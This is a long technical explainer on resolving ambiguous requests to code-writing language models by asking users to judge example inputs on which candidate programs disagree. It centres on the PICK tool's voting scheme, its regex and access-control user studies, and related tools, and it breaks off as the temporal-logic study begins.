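# Choosing between AI-generated programs by voting on examples where they disagree

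## Why several programs fit one request, and how a question tells them apart

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a computer program from a request in ordinary words. The request seldom specifies everything the program should do, so a model that answers it several times may return programs that all fit the request but behave differently. One way to choose between them is to find an input on which they disagree and ask the person who made the request what the program should do with it. The person can answer without reading any code, and the programs that contradict the answer can be discarded.

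The method predates language models and comes from program synthesis, the branch of computer science that builds programs automatically from a description of what they should do. Users of synthesis tools often describe a program by a few examples of its inputs and outputs, and as Shriver, Elbaum and Stolee note in *At the End of Synthesis*, many programs can fit such a weak description. People who ask language models for programs now face the same problem. The programs a tool generates for one request are the candidates. The target is the program that does what the person wants, whether or not it is among the candidates.

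### Requests with more than one right answer

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) shows that even a simple request, to remove duplicates from a list of integers, can be read in two ways. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Language models typically write the first, according to Lahiri. Its code is sound and does what many people would mean. It is wrong only for someone who meant the second, and only that person can detect the mistake, because nobody else knows what they meant.

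Some requests have no standard answer. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, presents PICK, a tool that asks people about examples. It describes a developer who wants a pattern that recognises the countries of "North America". It is unclear whether the Caribbean counts, and even the list of the world's countries is politically disputed. The program has to include or exclude each disputed case, and the developer can't look up which choice is right for this particular program.

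Prasad and colleagues conclude that better models will not make the problem go away. A request for a pattern that matches dates, for example, leaves open whether the day or the month comes first, which formats count and which calendar applies. They argue that as models improve, people will spend less effort rejecting plainly wrong candidates and more telling plausible ones apart, but they offer no measurements of this. A stronger model may well guess the common reading more often, or pick up the convention from the surrounding project, so that fewer requests need a question, but it cannot find a preference that the person has not expressed anywhere.

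### Why reading the code is not enough

A person could in principle read a generated program to see which interpretation of an ambiguous request it implements, but this can go badly with regular expressions, or regexes, which are PICK's first use case. A regex is a compact pattern that describes a set of strings (sequences of characters). Programmers use regexes to check, for instance, that a form field holds a plausible postcode. In a regex, `[0-9]` stands for any one digit, a vertical bar means "or", `a+` means one or more copies of the letter a, and `a*` means zero or more copies. The set of strings that a regex matches is its language. The language of `a+` contains a, aa, aaa and so on, and the language of `a*` contains all of those plus the empty string.

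In September 2025 Prasad and colleagues had GPT-5 write a regex to check whether a string in the form dd-mm-yyyy is a valid date. The pattern that they print, as the sort of answer a developer might get, opens like this:

`^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])`

A hyphen and four digits for the year follow. The pattern came with a warning that it checks only the string's structure, not whether the day exists in that month. It also has a fault that the warning does not cover. It accepts only 01 to 12 as the first pair of digits and 01 to 31 as the second, so it expects the month first and rejects 25-12-2026. A follow-up request for real date validity produced a pattern about four times as long, with nested brackets and one branch for the 31st, one for the 29th and 30th, one for 29 February in leap years and one for all other days.

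Few developers will check that regex by eye, as Prasad and colleagues point out. It is also wrong. The branch for the other days begins with `0[1-9]|1\d|2[0-8]-`, where `\d` means any digit. The vertical bars cut off the days 01 to 19 from the month and year that should follow, so the pattern accepts the bare string "05" as a date. Finding this error in the code takes patience and a good knowledge of how regexes group their parts, but anyone asked whether "05" is a full date could answer in a second.

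Experience with regexes helps less than one might hope, because people can hold firm misconceptions about a notation they use regularly. In the PICK user study, 50 people chose from lists of candidate regexes by reading them. Of the 13 who said they regularly use or write regexes, none got both of the two hardest problems right.

The same goes for database queries. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents APEL, a tool for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One request in the paper asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A candidate query lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then returns the names that appear in both lists. Zhong and colleagues consider this error hard to spot even for experts, because the query sounds like the request. But the error shows up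 in a tiny database where Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The query returns "Alice", although neither student owns both.

The person could also write tests, but they would have to think of the awkward cases, such as two students who share a first name, which is most of the difficulty. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) cites earlier research in which users found it hard to write enough tests in advance to tell the suggested programs apart.

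### Why a second model is not enough either

Many tools that turn prose into formal notation use a language model to check a language model's output. This catches slips, but it does not help when the request itself is mistaken or unclear, because the checker has only the same words to work from. It also fails when both models share a misconception. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example from a set of programming puzzles. The puzzle required a selection with at least as many black balls as white ones, but the generated program always selected equal numbers of each. A separately generated check, a condition that any correct output was supposed to meet, contained the same flawed reasoning, so the program passed.

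In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models did so more often. These were exam-style questions rather than programming tasks, so the figure does not carry over directly to code, but the trend gives some reason to doubt that stronger models will check each other better.

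Disagreement between programs is more informative than one model's opinion of another. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that if two programs for one task give different outputs on the same input, at least one of them is wrong. Let *E* be the probability that a generated program errs on a random input, and *I* the probability that two independently generated programs disagree on it. Each program errs with probability *E*, and they can disagree only if at least one errs, so *I* ≤ 2*E*, and any disagreement proves that the model makes errors on the task.

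Programs can also agree and still be wrong. With ten programs per task, Valentin and colleagues found disagreement in 69% of the tasks with errors on one benchmark and 66% on another. In the remaining third, the comparison showed no difference even though programs were wrong. Going from ten programs to fifty raised the detection rate by only eight percentage points. When programs do disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is right. The proof also assumes that each task has one correct behaviour. For an ambiguous request, the correct behaviour depends on who is asking, and that person has to supply the missing information.

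So it can make sense to ask the person, provided the questions meet two conditions that Prasad and colleagues set. The questions must be meaningful, because people who have to approve long abstract formulas will click through them, as they do with security warnings. They must also not demand too much, because people tire and make more errors as the number of questions grows, even when the questions are easy.

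### The loop

A tool that meets these conditions needs a way to tell whether candidates behave differently or are just written differently. Two programs are equivalent if they behave the same on every input, so two regexes are equivalent if they match the same strings. For example, `aa*` (one a, then zero or more a's) is equivalent to `a+`. No example can distinguish equivalent candidates, and the tool doesn't need to distinguish them. The regexes `a*` and `a+` are not equivalent, but they differ only on the empty string, which a tool that tries strings at random could easily miss.

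Software can determine whether two regexes are equivalent and, if they are not, compute a string on which they differ. Valentin and colleagues point out that no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. A tool for Python or SQL can run the candidates on many inputs and look for a difference, but if it finds none, the candidates may still differ on an input it never tried.

The procedure itself has four steps:

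1. Generate several candidates for the request, from one model or from several.
2. Find a distinguishing input, which is a concrete input on which at least two live candidates behave differently. A live candidate is one that the answers so far have not eliminated.
3. Ask the person about that input.
4. Eliminate the candidates that contradict the answer. Go back to step 2 unless the live candidates are all equivalent or none is left.

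Suppose a model returns three candidate programs for the request "round to a whole number". Half-up rounds to the nearest whole number, and rounds exact halves up. Half-to-even also rounds to the nearest, but rounds exact halves to the even neighbour, which keeps long sums from drifting upwards. Truncation drops everything after the decimal point.

| Input | Half-up | Half-to-even | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
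| 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

All three candidates return 2 for the input 2.4, so a person who confirms that 2 is right rules out none of them. The input 2.5 is a distinguishing input because the candidates disagree on it. If the person wants 3, only half-up remains and the loop stops after one question. If the person wants 2, half-to-even and truncation both remain, and the tool has to ask about another input, such as 3.5. An answer of 4 then leaves only half-to-even, and an answer of 3 leaves only truncation.

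No single input can tell all three candidates apart. Each candidate always returns one of the two whole numbers on either side of the input, so at least two of them must agree. The tool can still choose between inputs that split the candidates the same way. For example, 2.7 makes the same split as 3.5, since it gives 3, 3 and 2, and it is easier to answer for someone who has never thought about exact halves.

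The example assumes that the person answers correctly. PICK and APEL both allow for mistakes. PICK normally removes a candidate only after a second answer contradicts it, and APEL lowers a candidate's probability instead of deleting it. The example also assumes that the program the person wants is among the candidates. Someone who wanted every fraction rounded up would answer 3 for the input 2.5 and end up with half-up, which is the wrong program.

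### Four ways to put the question

The person's task at step 3 depends on the tool. The simplest task is to accept or reject an example, such as 2.5 becoming 3. In PICK, the person decides whether a string fits the request. TiCoder, a tool for Python that Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, shows a test, which is a function call with a proposed result. Lahiri gives a short session in which the request is to find the elements that two lists share. The user approves a test in which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3], then rejects one in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. The rejection eliminates every candidate that keeps repeated elements.

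The person can instead supply the right output, for example by saying what 2.5 should become. A Technion page on program synthesis describes the loop this way, and synthesis tools have taken this approach since at least *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010). The right output can carry more information than a yes or a no, and it may be one that no candidate produced. Supplying it can take more work, though, because it may be a table with forty rows rather than a whole number.

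APEL spares the person that work by letting them choose among the candidates' outputs, such as whether 2.5 should become 2 or 3. Someone who cannot write a query, or easily write out its result, may still recognise the right result in a short list. Prasad and colleagues cite psychological research to support the general point that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. For regexes, the forms described so far are nearly the same, because a regex can only match a string or not match it.

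In the most recent form, the person chooses among described behaviours. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a tool called Socrates that works this way, presented in *Choose, Don't Label*. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, the person might choose whether the program should return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. They moved away from single examples because these can be tedious to judge. In their illustration, Alice wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own. The one edited picture she provides also fits a program that blurs everyone who is not smiling, and another that blurs everyone who is not blonde. A crowded photograph might separate these programs very well, but Alice would have to label every face in it.

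A question that describes a behaviour covers a whole class of inputs. In the rounding example, no single number separates all three candidates, but the question "when a number lies exactly halfway between two whole numbers, should it go up, go to the even one, or lose its fraction?" does. The drawback is that the person has to judge a rule stated in words, and PICK's designers turned to concrete examples because they expected people to judge abstract statements badly.

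## PICK: votes on example strings that count for every candidate

PICK, short for Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout, runs this loop for notations in which software can compare two candidates completely. A developer accepts or rejects short examples. Prasad and colleagues, who presented PICK at the programming conference ECOOP in 2026, built versions for three notations, all with essentially the same interface. In the regex version, the examples are strings. In the version for access-control policies, which determine who may do what in a computer system, each example is a request, such as a teaching assistant asking to grade a submitted assignment. In the version for linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how a system should behave over time, each example is a trace, or sequence of states, such as which of three coloured lights are on at each moment.

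The regex version is also a working extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. It gets its candidates from whichever language model the developer has selected in the editor, according to Prasad and colleagues' documentation.

### Where the candidates come from

PICK works the same way wherever the candidates come from, and Prasad and colleagues describe four ways to get them. The simplest is to send the request to several models, which may interpret the same words differently because their training differs. The choice of models depends on the developer's subscriptions, and a regional model may do much better on a request in a language other than English. A tool can also send the request to one model several times, perhaps at a higher temperature, which makes the answers more random.

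Repeated answers can all share a mistake, as Valentin and colleagues found. The other two sources don't depend on models disagreeing. One is syntactic mutation, a software-testing technique in which a tool mechanically alters a candidate, for example by turning `a+` into `a*`. Producing variants this way takes little compute, but many of them are variants that no one would ever intend.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, illustrate the problem with the rule that whenever a vehicle's engine is on, its headlight must be on at that moment or later. In LTL this is G(e → F h), where e means "the engine is on", h means "the headlight is on", G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". Randomly changing an operator might produce G(e ∧ F h), where ∧ means "and", which would require the engine to be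 on all the time. Hardly anyone would read the original rule that way, so a question that rules out this formula would waste the person's time.

The last source is semantic mutation, which makes only changes that match known human mistakes. LTL users often expect a G to apply where the formula has none. Removing the G from the example gives e → F h, which applies only at the first moment. If the engine starts later, the headlight never has to come on. About 29% of the wrong answers given to the LTL tutor fitted this misconception, more than any other. The tutor picks questions that exercise each learner's weak spots, so the share may overstate how common the mistake is. Still, people do make it, so the choice between these two formulas is realistic. The drawback is that someone must first catalogue the mistakes for each notation, which took several years of research for LTL.

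Prasad and colleagues suggest about four candidates as a default, which gives the person a real choice without boring or overwhelming them. This is a rule of thumb, and the right number depends on how many plausible alternatives there are. Leaving out a reasonable candidate may exclude the target. An extra candidate also adds less work than it would if the person judged candidates one by one, because each answer counts for all of them.

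### What PICK needs from a notation

PICK finds a string on which candidates A and B disagree by computing the set of strings that A matches and B does not. This set is L(A) ∩ ¬L(B), where L(A) is the language of A (the set of strings it matches), ¬L(B) is the set of strings outside the language of B, and ∩ means intersection. The strings that B matches and A does not form the set L(B) ∩ ¬L(A).

The formal requirements follow from these two expressions. The notation must be closed under negation and intersection, meaning it can express the complement of any language it describes and the overlap of any two. Equality must be decidable, so that software can always determine whether two candidates are equivalent, which is true exactly when both sets of disagreements are empty. Software must also be able to draw examples from these sets without too much computation.

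Regexes in the textbook sense meet all of these requirements. Software can convert a regex into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one character at a time. The string matches if the automaton ends in an accepting state. To compare two regexes, the software runs both automata on the same characters and searches for a sequence that leaves only one of them in an accepting state. That sequence is a distinguishing input. If none exists, the regexes are equivalent.

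The regular expressions `a*` and `a+` differ only on the empty string. Before reading any characters, the automaton for `a*` is in an accepting state and the one for `a+` is not. After the first `a`, both accept, and they keep accepting as long as only `a`s follow. Any other character makes both reject. The search has then covered every state without finding another difference.

Many programming languages add regex features that this method doesn't cover, such as matching a repeat of the text that an earlier part matched. Prasad and colleagues also point out that the same regex can behave differently in different tools, so a person may choose a regex that is right in one tool but wrong in another.

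Access-control policies need an extra step because the number of users and documents has no fixed limit. Tools for analysing policies commonly assume a reasonable limit, which lets a solver for logical formulas find where two policies disagree.

PICK also has a practical requirement that people find the examples easy to judge, so the examples should be short and self-contained. A policy can grow to hundreds of lines, but a request always consists of who wants to do what to which resource. Similarly, a complicated date regex still matches strings as short as 2026-03-31. Database queries are a poor fit because a person may have to check a query's result against the underlying tables. They also fail the formal requirements, since no procedure can compare every pair of queries.

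The extension's code has two parts. One keeps the votes and determines when to stop, and it does not depend on the candidates' notation. The other, the analyser, does depend on the notation. It checks whether a candidate matches an example, checks whether two candidates are equivalent, and finds a distinguishing input. According to Prasad and colleagues, a programmer only has to replace the analyser to adapt PICK to a new notation.

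### How PICK finds the next two strings

Suppose one candidate expects dates with the month first and another expects the day first. Both match 05-06-2026, so asking about that string can't distinguish them. The string 12-25-2026 is only in the first candidate's language, and 25-12-2026 is only in the second's. When two languages overlap like this, PICK can show one string that only the first contains and one that only the second contains.

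Sometimes one candidate matches every string the other matches, plus others, so only the broader candidate matches the strings they disagree on. Prasad and colleagues describe showing a string that both match next to one that only the broader candidate matches. For `a+` and `a*`, these could be "a" and the empty string.

PICK first groups equivalent candidates, so that it doesn't search for differences that don't exist. The algorithm that Prasad and colleagues print then takes the live candidates, with one representative for each group, and the strings that the person has already judged. It works as follows:

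1. Go through the pairs of live candidates. For a pair, draw a new string that one of them matches and the other doesn't. Stop after finding two strings.
2. If only one candidate is live, or the pairs have not supplied two new strings, pick a live candidate. Draw a new string that it matches and a new string that it doesn't match.
3. If there is no new string that it fails to match, draw a second one that it matches. If there is no new string that it matches, draw any new string made up of characters that appear in the candidate.
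4. If there are still fewer than two strings, fill the gap with strings that the person has already judged.

The later steps handle cases where the strings run out. For example, a regex that matches only "yes" and "no" has no new matching strings once the person has judged both words.

Because of step 2, PICK may continue when only one candidate is left. The person may not yet have accepted a string that this candidate matches, and PICK won't select it until they do. They then answer confirming questions, which test the remaining candidate instead of separating two. Prasad and colleagues suggest that developers of critical software could continue with such questions even after PICK has selected a candidate, to become more confident in it.

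The paper says the aim is to choose strings that divide the whole set of live candidates, so that each answer gives as much information as possible. But the printed algorithm takes any string on which some pair disagrees, without comparing how well different strings divide the set. With four live candidates, it could choose a string that only one of them matches, even if another string would split them two against two. If the person rejects the chosen string, only one candidate gets a downvote.

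Prasad and colleagues defend settling for good questions instead of the best ones. Finding the best string can take a lot of computation, and a long wait interrupts the person's work, so PICK limits the search to about one second. They also doubt that perfect questions would help much in practice, since people misjudge some strings and are unsure about others. New examples appeared almost instantly for regexes and LTL, but a rough prototype for access-control policies took a few seconds. A finished tool could hide much of that delay by computing the next pair while the person thinks about the current one.

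### How the votes count

The person accepts or rejects each string based on whether it fits the request. PICK treats every answer as a vote on all the candidates. It checks which candidates match the string and updates each candidate's upvote and downvote scores.

| Answer | Candidates that match the string | Candidates that do not match it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | One upvote | One downvote |
| Reject | One downvote | No change |
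| Unsure | No change | No change |

PICK eliminates a candidate once it has two downvotes (the elimination threshold) and can select a candidate only if it has at least one upvote. Both numbers are adjustable. Prasad and colleagues chose a threshold of two after pilot studies in which a threshold of one led many participants to eliminate every candidate. PICK automatically lowers the threshold when the candidates differ on too few strings for two downvotes to be possible, as with `a*` and `a+`.

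The table is lopsided because a candidate gets no upvote for failing to match a rejected string. If it did, it could win merely because the person had rejected whatever the other candidates matched. For example, a broken regex that matches no strings would get an upvote for every rejection. Under PICK's rule, it never gets an upvote, so PICK can never select it.

When the string is a distinguishing input, accepting or rejecting it always downvotes at least one live candidate, because at least one matches the string and at least one doesn't. If the target is among the candidates, a correct answer never downvotes it, because it matches every string that the person should accept and none that they should reject. Each mistake adds one downvote to it. With the usual threshold, the target stays in after one mistake, but a second mistake on another string eliminates it.

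The "unsure" answer lets people move past a string they can't judge and return to it later. Without it, they would have to guess, and a wrong guess would count against the target.

### An example run: Unix filepaths

Prasad and colleagues demonstrate the scoring with a request for "Unix filepaths", the addresses of files and folders. Slashes separate folder names. A path that begins with a slash starts from the top folder, and two dots stand for the folder one level up. The model returns four regexes, R1 to R4, and the person judges two strings in each round. The table gives each candidate's running totals of upvotes and downvotes, which start at zero.

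| Round | String | Answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/a/a` | Accept | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 0 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down |
| 1 | `../a/` | Accept | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 1 down | 0 up, 2 down | 2 up, 0 down |
| 2 | `/a` | Accept | 2 up, 1 down | 1 up, 2 down | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up, 0 down |
| 2 | `//` | Reject | 2 up, 2 down | 1 up, 2 down | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up, 0 down |

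R1 and R4 match `/a/a`, so they get an upvote when the person accepts it, while R2 and R3 get a downvote. The second string, `../a/`, splits the candidates differently. R2 and R4 match it and get an upvote, and R1 and R3 get a downvote. R3 now has two downvotes and is out. R1 and R2 have one each and stay in. (The paper's commentary on the run mixes up some of the candidates, but its table of votes is consistent.)

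In the second round, the person accepts `/a`, which R1 and R4 match. R2 doesn't match it, so it gets its second downvote and is eliminated. The person then rejects `//`. Only R1 matches that string, so it also gets its second downvote and is eliminated. R4 gets no upvote for not matching `//`, but it already has three from the accepted strings. It is the only candidate left, and PICK selects it after four answers.

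Someone else might well have accepted the last string, `//`, because Linux treats it as another way to write the top folder. R1 and R4 would then both have had three upvotes and one downvote, and PICK would have had to ask about more strings. The request doesn't specify whether `//` should count, so the person has to decide.

PICK keeps counting votes for eliminated candidates, which is why R3's downvotes rise to three after it is out. People can change earlier answers, and a change may bring a candidate back. Suppose that at the end of the run the person realises they wanted only paths that start from the top folder, and changes their answer on `../a/` to a rejection. R1 loses the downvote it got for not matching that string, and one of R4's upvotes becomes a downvote. Both now have two upvotes and one downvote, so R1 is live again and the choice between them is undecided.

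A run can also end with every candidate eliminated. Prasad and colleagues mention that a person's answers could instead contradict each other without ever leading to a selection or to the elimination of every candidate.

### Why PICK shows two strings at once

The word "pairwise" in PICK's name means that the person sees two strings side by side. They judge each one separately, and can accept both, as in the first round above, reject both, or give different answers. They don't choose the better string. That would be a different question, since one valid string can be a better example of a path than another.

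Prasad and colleagues trace the idea of showing two examples to a theory of perceptual learning that James and Eleanor Gibson published in 1955, with evidence that people distinguish similar things more precisely when they see them side by side. Later research developed this into the theory of contrasting cases, which recommends showing people several examples together, chosen so that the differences draw attention to a feature they might otherwise overlook. For example, someone who tastes two wines in turn may notice a feature that they would have missed with only one. The research also recommends showing examples that don't belong to a category as well as examples that do.

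PICK follows this theory only in part, as its designers acknowledge. It picks strings because the candidates disagree on them, and doesn't check that the two strings differ in only one feature. In the example run, `/a` and `//` differ in a single character, so the contrast is clear. But `/a/a` and `../a/` differ both in how they begin and in whether they end with a slash, so the pair doesn't draw attention to either feature in particular. A display option highlights the characters that differ, which helps most when there are few of them.

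A list of all earlier answers stays on screen for a similar reason. Seeing the accepted and rejected strings together may help people spot one that doesn't belong. Participants in the user studies changed a few of their answers.

It isn't clear how much showing strings in pairs helps. The regex study compared PICK with choosing from a static list of regexes, and compared PICK with and without that list on the screen. No group used a version that showed one string at a time, so the study can't separate the benefit of contrasting two strings from the benefit of judging examples in general.

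### Wording and suggested strings

PICK groups equivalent candidates and keeps all of them, because their wording can matter. A developer may find `a+` easier to read than `aa*`, and whoever maintains the program later has to read it too. When a group wins, the developer can look through its versions and choose the wording they prefer.

PICK also keeps any descriptions, confidence scores and warnings that the model supplies with its candidates. Prasad and colleagues don't consider these reliable in general, but a warning can be valuable when the request is impossible. For instance, no regex in the textbook sense can recognise correctly nested HTML. A model may have learned this in training, whereas comparing the candidates would only show where they differ.

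People can choose whether to see the candidate regexes while they vote. An experienced developer might gain confidence by comparing the strings with the regexes, but someone who misunderstands the notation might misread a regex and judge the strings by that misreading. In the user studies, showing the candidates made no significant difference to accuracy.

PICK can prompt the model for interesting strings in addition to those the algorithm computes. Prasad and colleagues explain the advantage with dates. The string 10-10-2012 may be ideal for separating two candidates, perhaps because one requires hyphens and the other slashes. But it doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first, so a person could accept it without thinking about the order. The model might instead generate 22-04-2012, where the day must come first because there is no 22nd month. Such a string may separate fewer candidates.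 If all of them match it, accepting it removes none, but rejecting it would count against all of them and show that something is wrong.

The developer can also add strings with the first request or during the voting, or edit a string that PICK shows them. Seeing a computed string, the developer sometimes thinks of a better one. For example, someone who sees 10-10-2012 might change it to 31-02-2012 to check whether the candidates accept impossible dates. PICK keeps these strings and the votes on them if the developer revises the request.

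### How PICK differs from training on human feedback

Prasad and colleagues compare PICK with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training AI systems. In RLHF, people usually see pairs of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer from each pair. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions guide further training of the first model toward answers people like.

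PICK's designers consider it closer in spirit to RLHF than to the automatic loops of program synthesis and verification that also inspired it, because those loops don't involve people. But PICK and RLHF have little in common in their algorithms or aims. RLHF uses human judgments to improve a general-purpose model. In PICK, a person is looking for one particular regex, policy or formula and votes to choose among the candidates, which doesn't change the model that wrote them. If the developer revises the request, PICK sends the earlier votes to the model as guidance, then checks the new candidates against those votes itself, because the model may not have followed them.

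Because of this difference in aim, PICK can also give different results to people who disagree, whereas training a model on many people's preferences requires reconciling them somehow. For example, two developers who disagree about whether `//` is a filepath can get different regexes from the same four candidates.

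## What the PICK user studies found

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK in three studies, one for each notation, recruiting participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the regex and access-control studies, some participants used PICK while others read the candidates and chose one, as a developer might when a chatbot offers several answers. In the LTL study everyone used PICK, and the researchers compared them with people who had written LTL formulas for much the same descriptions in earlier research. PICK users did better in almost all comparisons. Still, in the regex and access-control studies, between 16% and 42% of them got the wrong result, depending on the problem.

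### How the studies worked

Each version of each task had 50 participants, all with programming experience. The regex study also required them to have at least seen regexes before, and the other two required familiarity with Boolean logic ("and", "or" and "not"). Participants worked through a tutorial and a tour of the interface before they started. In the access-control and LTL studies, they also practised on three or four examples with feedback, and could continue whatever their score. Those two studies took about half an hour on average and paid five dollars.

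The researchers fixed the right answer to each problem in advance. They counted a participant as accurate if that person ended with the correct candidate or, where no candidate was correct, rejected them all. In the regex study, the instructions were to judge examples by the description as written, not by one's own intuitive reading of it, as Prasad and colleagues explain in their documentation. Fixed answers make accuracy measurable, but they also mean that the studies don't cover the case where only the person making the request knows what it means.

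Participants used an earlier version of PICK. It looked much like the current release, but a candidate needed four upvotes before PICK could select it, instead of today's default of one, so participants had to answer more confirming questions. In the regex study, it also used a cruder method to choose strings, so participants had more of them to judge.

### Regexes

The regex study had four problems, each with four candidates:

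- abWords: words that contain only the letters a and b, have at least two letters, and have a b in every even position.
- Times: valid 24-hour times such as 09:30, with two digits for the hour and two for the minutes.
- Dates: valid dates in the form mm/dd/yyyy.
- VarNames: variable names that start with a letter or an underscore and continue with any number of letters, digits or underscores.

One group saw only the list of candidates. They could choose a regex, answer that none was correct, or say they were unsure. A second group used PICK with the list visible, and a third used PICK without the list. The table shows the percentage of each group that got each problem right.

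| Problem | List only | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| abWords | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| VarNames | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Prasad and colleagues compared the groups with chi-squared tests and counted p-values below .05 as significant. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups' methods made no real difference. On abWords and Dates, both PICK groups did significantly better than the group with only the list (p < .001 each time). On Times, only the PICK group with the hidden list did significantly better (p = .02), and on VarNames neither PICK group did.

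The Times result is weak evidence. The researchers ran twelve comparisons on these four problems, and a strict correction for that many tests would lower the significance threshold from .05 to about .004. They also report the result inconsistently, marking a significant difference for Times in their table but describing it in the text as a problem without one. The abWords and Dates results easily meet the stricter threshold.

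The wrong answers to abWords show how an example can help. The correct regex is `((a|b)b)+(a|b)?`, where the question mark makes the last letter optional. Of the 50 people who saw only the list, 19 chose `((a|b)b)+`. That regex repeats a block of two letters, so it matches only words of even length and rejects "aba", which fits the description. The missing case is easy to overlook in the regex, but someone who sees "aba" only has to check whether its second letter is a b.

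VarNames may have gone less well because of the strings PICK had to use. One of the wrong candidates differs from the correct one only on strings made entirely of underscores. A participant who makes no mistakes can eliminate it only by accepting two such strings, for example `_` and `__`, as variable names. The description allows them, but they hardly look like names, and a person who rejects them out of habit votes against the correct candidate.

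### A problem with no correct candidate

Every candidate in the Dates problem was wrong, but participants didn't know this. The first candidate required a two-digit year. The second gave every month except February 30 days, so it rejected 31 January. The third swapped the month lengths, giving 30 days to January and the other 31-day months, and 31 days to April, June, September and November. The fourth accepted any digits, including 99/99/9999.

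Among the people who saw only the list, 13 of 50 correctly answered that none of the regexes worked. Nineteen chose the third candidate, seven the second, six the first and none the fourth, and five were unsure. The third candidate wrongly accepts 04/31/2024 and rejects 01/31/2024, though it looks careful because it treats long months, short months and February separately. Prasad and colleagues think people guessed because the patterns, the longest in the study, were too tedious to work through. With PICK, about two-thirds of the participants eliminated all four candidates.

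The rule of four upvotes probably contributed to that success. Suppose a participant has eliminated three of the date regexes, and the last one has two upvotes and one downvote. The study version continued with confirming questions, any of which might show that the last regex is also wrong. Under the current default of one upvote, PICK would stop and select it. The installed tool may therefore catch fewer of these cases unless the developer raises the setting.

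Careless answers can also eliminate every candidate, and on Dates the researchers would have counted that as correct. In the access-control study, where one policy was always correct, PICK's users still eliminated every policy more often than people who chose from a list, so careless answers probably account for some of the successes on Dates.

Regular regex practice seems to have helped very little in the list-only group, where people had to choose by reading. According to the researchers' breakdown, regular users got about 44% of the four problems right and everyone else got 39%. These averages are more informative than the fact that none of the 13 regular users (12 in the breakdown) got both abWords and Dates right. Only 22% of the group solved abWords and 26% solved Dates, so if the two results were independent, about 6% of people would solve both, which is less than one person in 13.

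### Access-control policies

The second study had three problems about access policies, in which permission could depend on attributes such as whether a document was under audit. The Accounting problem covered how administrators and accountants read and edit documents, and no one still in training could edit. Grading covered who could view and grade assignments. Technology covered access to servers and firewalls, and only on-call staff could perform privileged actions after hours. In all three, one person could hold two roles, such as student and teaching assistant, which is easy to forget when reading a policy.

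A language model wrote a policy for each description, and the researchers checked it and used it as the correct candidate. They altered it to produce three wrong candidates. One permitted too many requests, one permitted too few, and one wrongly permitted some requests and wrongly denied others. The three groups worked under the same conditions as in the regex study.

| Problem | List only | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
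|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both PICK groups did significantly better than the list-only group on Accounting. On Grading, only the PICK group with the visible list did, and on Technology neither did. But groups of 50 are too small to detect differences of this size reliably. On Grading, a gap of 22 percentage points was significant (p = .04) and a gap of 20 points was not (p = .07). The 14- and 18-point gaps on Technology could well be real too. All six PICK results are higher than the corresponding list-only results, which would be unlikely if PICK had no effect.

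When people with only the list chose a wrong policy, they usually chose one that was too broad or too narrow, and seldom the mixed one. Either mistake could go unnoticed for some time, because the chosen policy handles most requests correctly. A policy that is too broad is a security hole, and people are unlikely to report having access they shouldn't have.

### Showing or hiding the candidates

The two PICK groups did not differ significantly on any problem in either study. The largest gap was on Times, where 84% were right with the list of candidates hidden and 66% with it visible (p = .06). Prasad and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether showing the candidates helps or hurts.

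In the regex study, 44 of the 50 participants in each PICK group still thought that seeing the list of regexes was useful or would have been. The list may also affect confidence. Of the 10 experienced regex users who saw it, 6 said they would have confidently chosen a regex for every problem without testing it on examples. Only 2 of the 14 experienced users in the other group said the same, though they had to imagine the list. These numbers are tiny, but if the list made people more confident without making them more accurate, that would be a reason to hide it at first.

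### Temporal logic: untrained users against trained ones

Besides G ("at every moment") and F ("now or later"), LTL has X ("at the next moment") and U ("until"). The formula p U q means that q becomes true at some point and p is true at every moment before then.

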